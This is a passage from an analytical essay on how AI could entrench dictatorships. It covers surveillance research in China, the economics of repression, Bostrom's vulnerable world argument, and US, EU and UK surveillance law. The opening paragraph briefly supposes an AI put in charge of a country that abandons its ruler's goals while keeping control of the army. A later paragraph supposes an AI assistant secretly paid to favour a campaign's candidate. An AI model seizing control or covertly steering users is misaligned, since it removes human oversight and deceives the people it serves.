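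A sufficiently capable AI might work out what the ruler would have wanted, and many copies could check each other's decisions. However, copies of one model would probably share its mistakes. Nobody has left an AI in charge of a country for even a year, so there is no evidence about how one would behave over centuries. An AI could also stop pursuing the ruler's goals but keep control of the army, so its failure might not help the people living under it.

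### Whether rival powers would protect citizens

Caplan's estimate depends mostly on how many countries there are. He puts the risk at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and at 25 per cent if only one is left. Foreign rivals can defeat a regime, shelter its exiles, or show its people and officials that another way of life is possible. 80,000 Hours also warns that a totalitarian world government wouldn't face pressure from other states, and argues that most countries would have strong reasons to stop a totalitarian superpower from emerging.

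Amodei warns that even if a balance of power protected rulers from each other, they could still repress their own people. He compares this outcome to the autocratic blocs of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

The Cold War gives some support to this view. Geddes and colleagues link the number of military and dominant-party dictatorships at the time to strategic support from the United States and the Soviet Union. When the rivalry ended, the number of dominant-party dictatorships fell by about half, and dictatorships that collapsed were more likely to be followed by democracy. Two rival AI powers might support friendly dictators in the same way, perhaps by giving them surveillance systems and drones.

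Caplan and Amodei could both be right, because they are worried about different outcomes. Several independent powers would make a single permanent world regime much less likely, but billions of people might still live under dictatorships that no outsider was willing to attack. It also matters whether a dictatorship's rivals are free, because a free country nearby can take in refugees and broadcast uncensored news, while another dictatorship has little reason to do either.

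Amodei wants democracies to build a lead in AI, then use it to contain autocracies and weaken them from inside. That might bring down some regimes, but it wouldn't necessarily free their people. Geddes and colleagues found that fewer than one in five dictatorships that fell to invasion, coup, uprising or insurgency became democracies, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through elections or rule changes. They caution that force may not be the cause, since violent falls may happen more often in countries where democracy was already less likely. West Germany and Japan did become democracies after military defeat, but the victors occupied them for years first.

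## Why rulers and companies would want such power, and what it costs them

Most rulers want to stay in office for the next year rather than build a regime that lasts forever. Surveillance is one way to do that, but they can also build hospitals, raise pensions or pay their generals more. How much a ruler spends on AI surveillance will depend on what these alternatives cost and on the non-financial drawbacks of surveillance.

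### Buying support or jailing opponents

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) describes how a ruler chooses between repression and buying support in a stable dictatorship without oil or similar wealth. A few citizens are radicals who would organise a protest, and many more are moderates who might join one. The ruler would like to jail the radicals, but they hide their views. Paying them off is expensive, and they could take the money and protest anyway. The ruler therefore buys off the moderates with things everyone can use, such as clinics and welfare, so that they won't join the radicals' protest.

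Better information makes jailing radicals cheaper for a ruler than funding clinics to placate moderates. Suppose a city of one million has 100 radicals, and the clinics that keep its moderates at home cost $50 per resident, or $50 million a year. Arresting and holding one person costs $10,000. If a test flags 99 radicals and 9,999 innocent people, jailing them all would cost about $101 million, so the ruler would do better to keep the clinics. With a test that flags 94 radicals and 1,000 innocent people, the arrests would cost only about $11 million, and he would save $39 million by closing the clinics. The calibration dilemma would remain, since six radicals would be free and 1,000 innocent people would be in prison.

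### Police databases in Chinese counties

Xu tested this theory on the Golden Shield Project, a surveillance system that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. The first phase, completed in 2005, linked population databases to internet monitoring and to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. A later phase, the 3111 Initiative, added street cameras. Some places finished earlier than others, so Xu could compare changes in spending and arrests in the early places with changes elsewhere over the same years. The comparison works only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

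About 40 of China's 320 or so prefectures had finished the first phase of the Golden Shield by 2005. Afterwards, spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose 11.6 per cent more in counties in those prefectures than in others. A second method, which allows for each county's earlier spending, puts the difference at 3.6 per cent. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. Neither includes the cost of the Golden Shield itself, most of which the central government paid.

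The average early county spent about 31 million yuan less on welfare than the trend elsewhere implied, about 10 million less on agriculture, and 29 million more on security. Welfare spending still grew in these counties, but more slowly. Xu argues that they weren't just moving money within a fixed budget, because the combined shortfalls were about 60 per cent larger than the extra security spending. That total includes a shortfall in education too small to distinguish from chance.

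For the camera phase, Xu used human rights groups' lists of political prisoners, which included 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017. The average county detained 0.13 people a year. Cameras added about 0.1, nearly doubling that number. By 2017 the difference between counties with and without early cameras had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that the remaining ones may have learned to hide.

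The evidence on arrests is stronger than the evidence on welfare. Xu identified the early prefectures from the ministry's awards for excellent work on the project, and places with unusually keen police may have differed in other ways. The results for the camera phase are also odd, since pilot counties had 2.4 per cent fewer hospital beds than expected and grew 12 per cent less cotton, but their schools and welfare homes showed no clear change. Xu uses harvests as a stand-in for farm spending, yet the pilot counties may have been turning farmland into suburbs faster than the controls for population and industry accounted for.

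A ruler who knows his opponents' names can punish them without the expense of imprisoning them. Xu cites Venezuela, where in 2004 Hugo Chávez's government obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him. It put the names into Maisanta, an easy-to-use searchable program that involved no AI, and distributed it to officials. The listed voters' earnings fell by 5 per cent, and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

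### Face recognition and local unrest

The counties Xu studied relied mostly on databases and keyword searches. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied what happened when Chinese police bought AI. It combined 9,267 news reports of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts and the software registrations of 7,837 face recognition firms. Police and other security bodies had signed 28,023 contracts with these firms. One contract, with a city police department in Heilongjiang province, was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

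Police bought more face recognition in the quarter after unrest. A one-standard-deviation rise in a prefecture's unrest increased its purchases by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, which suggests the police were reacting to it.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make face recognition look like a cause of protest. The researchers therefore used the weather, which police can't control. On days when there is unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and poor visibility affect whether people in a given prefecture also protest. They then checked whether the same conditions led to less unrest where police already had more face recognition.

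A one-standard-deviation increase in face recognition weakened the effect of the weather by about a quarter. Buying cameras as well weakened it by more than half, but cameras without face recognition made no noticeable difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, didn't weaken it either, so the result probably wasn't due to well-run local governments buying more technology of every kind.

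Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott. In the estimates for cameras and AI together, prefectures with more of both had more unrest in average conditions, and had less only when conditions clearly favoured unrest. Perhaps their police were buying because tension was rising, but the result leaves some doubt about how much unrest the purchases prevented overall. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI. The White Paper protests, which came after the period their data cover, broke out in a country where these systems were widespread.

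The purchases also changed police hiring. A year after buying face recognition, departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. A ruler worried about the cost or loyalty of his police would welcome both changes.

The firms also benefited. In the two years after its first police contract following unrest, a firm produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 49 per cent, including some for shops and other commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues think that access to government data and steady revenue may explain this, because a firm can reuse what it learns from police footage. They conclude that autocracy and AI can strengthen each other, because unrest leads governments to buy surveillance and those purchases fund better surveillance. However, they inferred each contract's political motive from its timing. They also looked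 only at face recognition, so they can't say whether the same engineers would have produced something more valuable in another field.

### The dictator's dilemma

In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe described a problem with ruling by fear that he called the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, so he can't know whether their support is real. His officials have the same reason to flatter him. Wintrobe's dictator therefore also buys loyalty, and overpays for it. He gives generals and officials more than they could expect from anyone else, so that they would lose out if he fell, whatever they think of him.

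Wintrobe also distinguished dictators by what they want. A "tinpot" wants palaces and foreign bank accounts, and represses people only as much as he must to keep that wealth. A totalitarian wants power over people for its own sake. On this reasoning, if surveillance became cheaper, the tinpot might feel safe sooner and spend the savings on himself, while the totalitarian would spend them on more control.

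Xu thinks digital surveillance largely solves the ruler's problem of not knowing who opposes him, because the police can observe what people do without asking them. But Xu accepts that arrests may teach people to hide their views better, so a government has reason to repress quietly. It could publicise a few cases as a warning and keep its methods secret. It would then lose much of the obedience that rulers get from the panopticon bluff.

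Obedience gained through surveillance may not last. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that constant monitoring makes Chinese citizens more compliant in everyday matters, because they regulate their own behaviour and observe each other. The effect weakens as people get used to being watched and reconsider the risk of breaking a rule. A ruler could restore it by punishing more people, but that would give citizens more reason to hide what they think.

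### Officials who protect themselves

A ruler needs officials to watch the population, and those officials have their own careers to protect. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that the Chinese government judges local officials partly by how well they maintain stability. They cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

The Golden Shield gives local officials a way to act on this incentive. Many Chinese people with a grievance against local officials travel to the provincial capital or Beijing to petition a higher authority. According to a Sichuan official whom Xu interviewed in 2015, the system alerts the local police when a petitioner on the police watch list books a ticket, and they send officers to stop the journey. This keeps the county's record clean, and the central government, which paid for most of the system, never hears the complaint.

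Better AI could help the central government check on local officials. A model in Beijing could read the original messages from every county and compare them with what those officials report, which no ministry had the staff to do. Local officials would still control some of the evidence, because they decide which complaints to write down and which arrests to call terrorism.

The same model could read the officials' own messages, and many would have something to hide. In 2019 the *South China Morning Post* reported on Zero Trust, an AI system that searched Chinese government databases for suspicious property transfers and other signs of corruption. It had caught 8,721 officials since 2012, yet only about 30 counties and cities had tried it, and some had switched it off. A ruler who needs his officials may have to exempt the senior ones from surveillance, which would leave him unable to monitor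 the people best placed to remove him.

### Lost trust and output

Surveillance also damages the economy that pays for it. The study by Lichter and colleagues cited earlier, which found that more Stasi informers left people less trusting of strangers, also examined livelihoods. In places with more informers, people had lower incomes after reunification, were more exposed to unemployment and were less likely to work for themselves. They also trusted institutions less. The economic results might be connected to the loss of trust, because someone who starts a business has to trust partners, customers and courts.

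Even a small loss of this kind would exceed the cost of the computers. A country of 100 million people who each produce $10,000 a year has an annual output of $1 trillion. Having a small model read everything its people say would cost $78 million by the earlier estimate. If the resulting distrust lowered output by just 1 per cent, the country would lose $10 billion, or 128 times as much. A government that takes a fifth of output in tax would lose $2 billion of revenue. But a ruler who fears for his life may accept that loss, particularly since his subjects bear the other $8 billion.

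Surveillance by software might do less social harm than the Stasi did. The Stasi's informers were people's own colleagues and friends, so East Germans learned to be wary of everyone they knew. Someone who discovers that a program reads her messages may come to hate the government without trusting her sister any less. Xu expects digital surveillance to do less social harm for this reason. But AI informers would bring back that distrust, because members of a private group would again have to wonder which friend was reporting them.

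### Rulers who no longer need their people

These costs matter to a ruler because he depends on his subjects' work for revenue. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that advanced AI could end this dependence. They compare it with the "resource curse" of some oil states, whose rulers get their money from oil and have little reason to educate their people. In their account, governments provide schools, health care and some freedom partly because healthy, educated people produce more and pay more tax. People can also bargain by striking or leaving. If AI and robots did nearly all the work, a government could tax a few data centres instead, and a general strike would not reduce its revenue. The ruler might then have no financial reason to keep his people healthy or even alive.

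Oil states show that this outcome isn't inevitable. Norway remained a democracy with generous public services after it found oil, because its institutions were already strong and voters controlled the money. The Gulf monarchies give their citizens subsidies and public jobs but little political power, and they treat many foreign workers badly. This suggests that a ruler with independent wealth may still buy citizens' support, but that those citizens have little say over how much they receive or whether the benefits continue.

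History also gives reason to doubt that people are well protected when rulers depend on their labour. East Germany needed its workers, and in 1961 it built a wall to stop them leaving. Slave owners depended on the labour of the people they enslaved. A ruler who needs people's work has a reason to keep them alive and productive, but he may get that work by force.

Economic growth would make it cheaper for a ruler to share wealth with citizens. At 15 per cent a year, the middle of the range Amodei thinks possible, an economy would quadruple in ten years, so payments that took 20 per cent of output at the start would take only 5 per cent by the end. Even a fairly selfish ruler might pay that to avoid trouble. But Xu's theory suggests that he would compare it with the cost of finding and jailing the people who would cause the trouble, which AI would also reduce. It is therefore safest for citizens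 to secure a lasting claim on the new wealth while the economy still depends on them.

### Selling surveillance abroad

A government that has paid to develop surveillance technology can recover some of the money, and gain influence, by exporting it. Among the firms studied in *AI-tocracy*, winning a police contract after unrest roughly tripled the chance of starting to export, raising it by three to four percentage points, but exporting was still rare. *AI-tocracy* identified 176 export deals in all, starting from sources collected by Steven Feldstein, a specialist in digital repression at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

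China has promoted such exports through its Digital Silk Road programme since 2017. Global Voices counts 11 "smart city" projects with Chinese participation in the United Arab Emirates, seven in Saudi Arabia and five in Turkey. These projects can include ordinary services such as traffic management as well as video surveillance and face recognition, so their number doesn't show how much repression they support. Iran has bought face recognition and internet filtering equipment from Chinese companies including Huawei and Hikvision, according to the free speech organisation Article 19. It has also bought a Russian face recognition system called FindFace, according to *Le Monde* and Forbidden Stories.

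Buyers of surveillance technology save years of research but come to depend on the seller for parts and updates. Russia sells surveillance software to other authoritarian states, yet up to 80 per cent of the cameras used in Russia in 2024 were Chinese products sold under Russian brands. A ruler who fears being watched should also worry that a foreign supplier might have access to the camera footage.

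Companies in democracies sell these tools as well. The export records that Beraja and colleagues used include the German company Bosch supplying security systems for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, and an Israeli company supplying Brazil's federal police. Chinese political prisoners sued the American company Cisco over networking hardware it sold for the Golden Shield. An exporter that doesn't want anyone repressed may still sell these tools rather than lose the customer to a competitor.

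### Emergencies, rivals and customers

For elected leaders, the most common reason to expand surveillance is probably fear of blame. Voters may hold a minister responsible if she rejects a monitoring programme and terrorists then attack, but few will notice if she approves one that never catches anyone. The NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records began after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and continued for more than a decade, though it achieved little. By the time an emergency ends, the agency running the programme has staff, suppliers and a budget to defend.

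Rivalry with other states is another reason to want this power, and it is hard to argue against in public. If China uses AI to analyse a billion people's communications, an American or British agency can say it must be able to do the same to foreigners. The software it builds will work equally well on its own country's citizens. The lead in AI that Amodei wants democracies to have would carry this risk too. Sania and colleagues add that oversight is often weakest where security and military institutions run a system centrally.

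Companies mostly want money, and people's obedience to the government doesn't by itself bring in any. An advertising company earns more when it can predict what people will buy and hold their attention longer. This takes much of the same data and skill as political surveillance, so the company ends up with a system others would like to use. A campaign could pay the company to make its AI assistant favour the campaign's candidate, just as a shop pays for a prominent place in search results. The main risk to the company would be losing users who noticed, but a company without serious competitors could lose a few without much harm.

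Governments can also reward companies with contracts, licences and protection from rivals, or punish them by withholding these. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic put the company's government business at risk. In China, the pressure can also fall on entrepreneurs themselves. Beraja and colleagues cite Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who they say was detained for months after angering the Communist Party. They suggest that entrepreneurs may protect themselves by selling surveillance technology to the state, because a regime that depends on a firm's products has less reason to seize the firm. This protection is stronger when the firm is more useful for controlling people.

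### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

Most of these motives are selfish or short-sighted, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a case for extensive surveillance that is neither. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, meaning beneficial, and some are grey, meaning they do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. People can't reliably tell a ball's colour before they draw it, and they can't put it back afterwards.

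Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home from common materials. Among billions of people, some would have used one out of hatred, madness or a wish to extort money, destroying city after city. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, such devastation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world gets much better at preventing individual crimes and at governing itself globally. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a halving of world output for more than a decade.

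Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" to show what prevention might require. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings, and a human officer looks at anything suspicious. Software hides faces and intimate images unless an investigation needs them, and other people and machines monitor the officers. Bostrom doesn't recommend building this now or claim to know that his "vulnerable world hypothesis" is true. He argues that if someone did invent a technology that would devastate civilization by default, a society that refused all such measures might not survive.

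If one person in ten million would use a homemade nuclear weapon, there would be 800 such people among the world's eight billion. A system that stopped 99 per cent of them would still allow eight attacks. A dictator can keep power while missing a third of his opponents, but Bostrom's system would have to catch almost everyone, in every country. Its task would be easier in one respect, because it would have to detect people physically building a weapon, not guess who might join a protest next month.

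Whoever controlled that system would have more power over people than any dictator has ever had. Its safeguards are software settings and staff rules, which a new government could change much faster than it could build the cameras. Bostrom acknowledges that a global surveillance system could help establish a tyranny and make it last. Officials in Henan used health codes against bank customers without any new technology, because everyone already had the app on their phone from the pandemic.

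Whether the protection is worth this risk depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose the system would cut the chance of devastation from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but create a 20 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. The system would be worth building only if the tyranny were less than about half as bad as the devastation. People who expect tyrannies to collapse after a few decades will judge this differently from those who think AI could make one permanent.

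Bostrom's argument supports watching everyone only if the dangerous technology can be made with ordinary materials and equipment. If a weapon requires synthetic DNA, enriched uranium or a large data centre, a government can monitor the few places that supply them instead of the whole population. That kind of monitoring would be of little use to a dictator looking for dissidents, because people don't need any of these things to organise a protest.

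## Laws and courts as limits on governments

Bostrom's panopticon depends on rules about who may look at the recordings and when. Democracies already have such rules for their police and intelligence agencies. Most were written when interpreting people's messages took human labour, and the need for that labour protected the public as much as the law did.

### What the Fourth Amendment covers

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches. A judge may issue a warrant only if there is probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe what the police will search (Bomboy, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*, 2026). The amendment binds every level of government but not private companies, and it generally doesn't protect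 foreigners abroad.

Judges enforce legal limits on police searches mainly by excluding illegally obtained evidence from criminal trials. That gives the police a reason to obey the limits if they want a conviction, but much less reason if they only want to know who attended a meeting.

For decades, US courts held that the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches does not cover information people voluntarily give to a company, a rule called the third-party doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for phone location records. Police had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records from phone companies without a warrant, and the Court ruled that this was a search.

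The Court went further on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police had no suspect, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant ordering Google to search its users' records for phones that had been within 150 metres of the building. Google narrowed the list in stages and gave police three names, including Okello Chatrie's. By six votes to three, the Court held that obtaining even two hours of his location data was a search, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).

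This matters for mass surveillance because police using a geofence start with a place and use it to find suspects. A geofence drawn around a square during a protest would identify much of the crowd. The Court didn't ban geofence warrants, and left a lower court to decide whether this one was valid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have ruled it invalid because no judge supervised how Google and the police narrowed the list.

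The ruling will probably not help Chatrie, because courts generally admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant, even if the warrant is later found defective. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, pointed out that Google now keeps location histories on users' phones instead of its own servers, so police could no longer get them from Google with a similar warrant. This change protects Google's users even from a government that ignores the judgment, unless officers seize their phones. But many other apps still send their users' locations to a company.

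### Recording every conversation in the street

*Katz v. United States* (1967), the source of the modern test of what counts as a search, supports Amodei's example of a government recording all public conversations. Justice John Harlan wrote in that case that the Constitution wouldn't protect conversations in the open from being overheard, because expecting privacy there would be unreasonable. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012) that courts should judge each act of surveillance separately. Under that approach, a million street recordings would not count as a search unless at least one of them did on its own.

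In *The Right to Quantitative Privacy* (2013), David Gray and Danielle Citron argued that the Fourth Amendment should restrict any technology capable of broad and indiscriminate surveillance, even if each observation would be lawful by itself. A federal appeals court came close to this position in 2021, when it narrowly ruled against Baltimore's use of aircraft that photographed most of the city during daylight. The images showed each resident only as a dot in a public place, but police could follow the dots from one place to another.

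*Chatrie* could support arguments for or against limits on surveillance. The majority rejected the idea that the Fourth Amendment applies only when police collect a lot of data. That helped Chatrie because the Court considers any phone location record private. But a government could use the same reasoning to argue that if a single remark in the street isn't private, the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect a billion of them either.

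Amodei is probably right about a microphone that picks up loud talk on one corner, but his claim is much less certain for a system that records everybody and builds a file on each person. He also considers only the Constitution, but the federal Wiretap Act restricts recording speech when the speaker reasonably expects that nobody is intercepting it, which could cover a quiet conversation on an empty street. Congress could weaken that statute with an ordinary majority. Amodei supports new legislation, or perhaps a constitutional amendment. An amendment would be much harder for a later government to repeal, but three-quarters of the states would have to approve it.

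### Data that agencies buy

*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* concerned data that police had demanded. When an agency buys data from a broker, it doesn't compel anyone, so it can argue that no search takes place. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) describes such purchases as entirely legal. It quotes Don Bell of the Project on Government Oversight, who compares them to a police officer paying a landlord to get into a tenant's flat.

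In a Senate speech, *FISA* (Wyden, 2026), the Democratic senator Ron Wyden said the FBI's director, Kash Patel, had confirmed that the bureau buys Americans' location data. He said immigration and border agencies and the Pentagon can also buy it, with almost no oversight. Wyden had asked several leading AI companies whether agencies could use their products to analyse bulk data on Americans, and none denied that they could.

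*Chatrie* may give opponents of these purchases a new argument. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't, "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", share private information with companies for them to pass on freely to the government, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. But the case didn't involve a sale, and people have to find out about a sale before they can challenge it. In 2013, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government had intercepted, or was about to intercept, their messages.

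In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it. Senator Ron Wyden and members of both parties are proposing a similar rule as part of a wider surveillance bill. Such a ban would still let companies, political campaigns and foreign governments buy the data. A law that stopped apps from collecting the data would protect people from all of these buyers.

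### The foreign intelligence exception

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let US agencies read foreigners' messages without a separate court order for each target. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence wrote procedures for choosing targets abroad and handling the messages collected. A special court that meets in secret could approve these procedures for up to a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Agencies then chose the targets themselves and ordered American phone and internet companies to provide the targets' messages.

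The law forbade agencies to target Americans, but messages that Americans sent to a target ended up in the same database as the target's other messages. FBI staff could search it for an American by name or email address without a warrant. Language models would make these searches more useful to a government that wanted to abuse them, because a model could summarise years of someone's messages that an agent would otherwise have to read.

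Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. The day before, 19 Republicans joined nearly all House Democrats in voting against a short extension, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). The Democrats were protesting Donald Trump's choice of Bill Pulte as temporary head of national intelligence. Some of the Republicans wanted a warrant requirement for searches about Americans.

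Collection under Section 702 continued after the law lapsed because the court had approved another year of surveillance in March, and a transition rule keeps its orders valid until they expire. A company that refuses to comply risks a fine of $250,000 a day, according to Michigan Public (2026). Jay Clayton, now the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse hadn't substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. In early December the government was still asking Congress to restore the law, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

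If Congress does nothing, the orders will expire on 17 March 2027. Agencies will then generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They might look for another legal authority for the surveillance. In June, two senior Republican senators asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

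### The case for lawful surveillance

Defenders of Section 702 point out that its targets are foreigners abroad, who have no Fourth Amendment rights. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that roughly 65 per cent of the president's daily security briefing depended on Section 702. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that losing it would increase the risk to American forces, according to the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026).

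Opponents of requiring a warrant for searches about Americans argue that it is unnecessary, because government agencies have already collected the messages lawfully. They say a warrant could also be impossible to get in time. For example, if foreign hackers are attacking an American hospital, an agent might search the messages for the hospital's name in order to warn it. No judge could find probable cause against the hospital, because it is the victim.

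The CIA calls Section 702 the most extensively overseen US intelligence tool. A 2024 reform law made 56 changes to it, according to CyberScoop, and FBI agents now usually need a supervisor's approval before searching the data for an American. In October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had implemented the new search rules. Adam Klein of the Strauss Center, a national security institute at the University of Texas, called the lapse of Section 702 an "untested experiment" at a time of serious threats.

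The argument for collecting foreigners' messages is stronger than the argument against requiring a warrant. A warrant rule could make exceptions for emergencies and for victims who consent to a search. Outsiders can't verify the claims about the programme's value, and Clayton's testimony doesn't help because the agencies never had to work without the data.

### An abuse that ended and one that continued

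The NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records is an example of oversight eventually working. Judges on the secret FISA court had approved it more than 30 times after hearing only the government's side. Senators on the intelligence committee knew about it but couldn't discuss it in public. Then Snowden's leaks made one of the court's orders public in June 2013.

The other checks began to work once the public knew about the programme. An independent oversight board reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme. Congress then banned bulk collection under that law, and the programme stopped in November. Without the leak, the appeals court would probably not have heard the case, since nobody could have shown that the NSA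 had their records.

The business-records law that the government had relied on expired in 2020, but agencies can still use it in some older investigations. Senator Wyden's office claims that the government more than quadrupled its collection under the expired law in a single year.

Improper searches of Section 702 data have been harder to stop. The FBI made more than 278,000 of them, according to an April 2022 court opinion described in Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*. They included searches for people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. These searches prompted many of the 2024 reforms.

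Patel now says more than 99 per cent of the FBI's searches follow the rules. But in March 2026 the FISA court reportedly found that staff were using filters to pick out Americans' messages without logging this as a search. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* points out that neither the audits nor the annual count includes such searches. If so, the 99 per cent covers only the searches the FBI recorded. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant requirement, says the Justice Department shut down one such filtering tool in 2024 and the FBI then used another. The NSA and CIA reportedly have similar tools.

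These accounts rely on press reports because the ruling is secret. The leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asked the government to publish it by 15 May, and Wyden says the government ignored them, according to Capitol Releases. The ruling was still secret in late October. The court found the problem, which shows that secret oversight can work up to a point. But the court relies on the agencies to tell it what they are doing, and Goitein (2026), a Brennan Center lawyer, testified that it still hears only from the government in too many cases.

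AI could make these audits much more thorough by checking every search instead of a sample. It couldn't check searches that an agency never logged, so an auditor would need logging that the agency can't switch off.

### The European Union's bans

The EU's AI Act goes further than US law by banning some uses of AI outright. These bans, set out in Article 5, have applied since February 2025. Several cover steps in the chain of control, but each leaves a gap.

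| Banned use | What the ban leaves out |
|---|---|
| Scoring people on their behaviour or personality | Treatment that is proportionate and related to the behaviour |
| Manipulating people into decisions they wouldn't otherwise make | Manipulation unlikely to cause significant harm |
| Predicting crimes from a person's profile alone | Software that supports a human assessment based on verifiable facts |
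| Collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV | Existing passport and police databases |
| Inferring politics or religion from biometric data, such as faces | Inferring them from what people write |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Searches for certain victims, serious threats and suspects in listed crimes |

The ban on manipulation would be hard to apply to the slow persuasion that Amodei fears. A regulator would have to prove that an assistant had distorted people's decisions and was reasonably likely to cause significant harm, which is difficult if each conversation shifts their opinions only slightly. The United States has no equivalent ban. Its annual spending laws bar agencies from funding unauthorised domestic propaganda, but the congressional auditors who investigate breaches can't punish anyone.

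Police who want to use live face recognition under the exceptions need a national law that allows it and approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. Searching stored footage isn't banned, so police can identify a crowd after a protest is over. The Act will regulate such searches as a high-risk use and forbids untargeted ones with no link to a crime.

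A government can provide that link by making the protest illegal. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that made it possible to ban Pride marches and extended police use of face recognition to minor offences, including attending a banned march. Lawyers disputed whether the system counted as live recognition. In June a huge crowd marched in Budapest anyway, and the police later said they wouldn't punish the participants. The size of the crowd probably protected people more quickly than the AI Act could have.

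The Act's biggest gap is its exemption for systems used exclusively for national security, the military or defence, even if a private company runs them. National authorities can fine companies up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for a banned use, but each country decides how far such fines apply to its own public bodies. The European Commission can sue a government in the EU's Court of Justice, but such cases usually take years.

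That court has put some limits on national security claims under other EU laws. In 2020 it ruled that a state could order phone companies to keep everyone's connection records only while it faced a serious threat, and only for a limited time. France's highest administrative court found in 2021 that the country faced such a threat, so the companies kept storing the data, subject to periodic review.

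### Britain's intelligence agencies

British law openly permits bulk surveillance. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the intelligence agencies can intercept large volumes of communications with an overseas connection, collect phone and internet records, and keep datasets mostly about people they don't suspect of anything. A minister has to approve each bulk warrant, and a judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, reviews the decision.

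The agencies also have their own section of the Data Protection Act 2018. They can set aside many of its rules when national security requires it. A certificate signed by a minister is conclusive evidence that the exemption is needed, although people directly affected can appeal. In 2024 Parliament loosened the controls on datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, which could include public social media posts.

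People who suspect unlawful surveillance can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which can examine secret evidence. In 2016 it ruled that the agencies had collected phone records and personal datasets unlawfully for more than a decade, because the public hadn't known about the practice and supervision had been inadequate. The government had already admitted to the collection by then, and a month later the 2016 Act gave it a firmer legal basis. After the ruling, the agencies kept collecting the data, under clearer rules and with review by a judge.

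### A judgment that Russia could ignore

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester who was facing prison. Police found pictures of him on the messaging service Telegram and detained him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration.

Glukhin took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which rules on breaches of the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the judges unanimously found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Russian law didn't require police to record their use of face recognition, but the judges inferred that police had used it because the government didn't deny it or explain how else police had found him so quickly. Allowing this kind of inference helps victims who could never get proof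 from the police.

The judgment did not restrain the Russian police. The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the convention, had expelled Russia in March 2022 after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The court could still rule on events before September 2022, but Russia had already passed a law under which it would not carry out new judgments. The ruling matters more in the 46 countries that remain members, whose courts can use it against their own police. Amodei would like the world to treat some large-scale AI surveillance as a crime against humanity. Such a rule would also be hard to enforce against a ruler until he lost power or travelled to a country willing to arrest him.

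### When the government controls the enforcers

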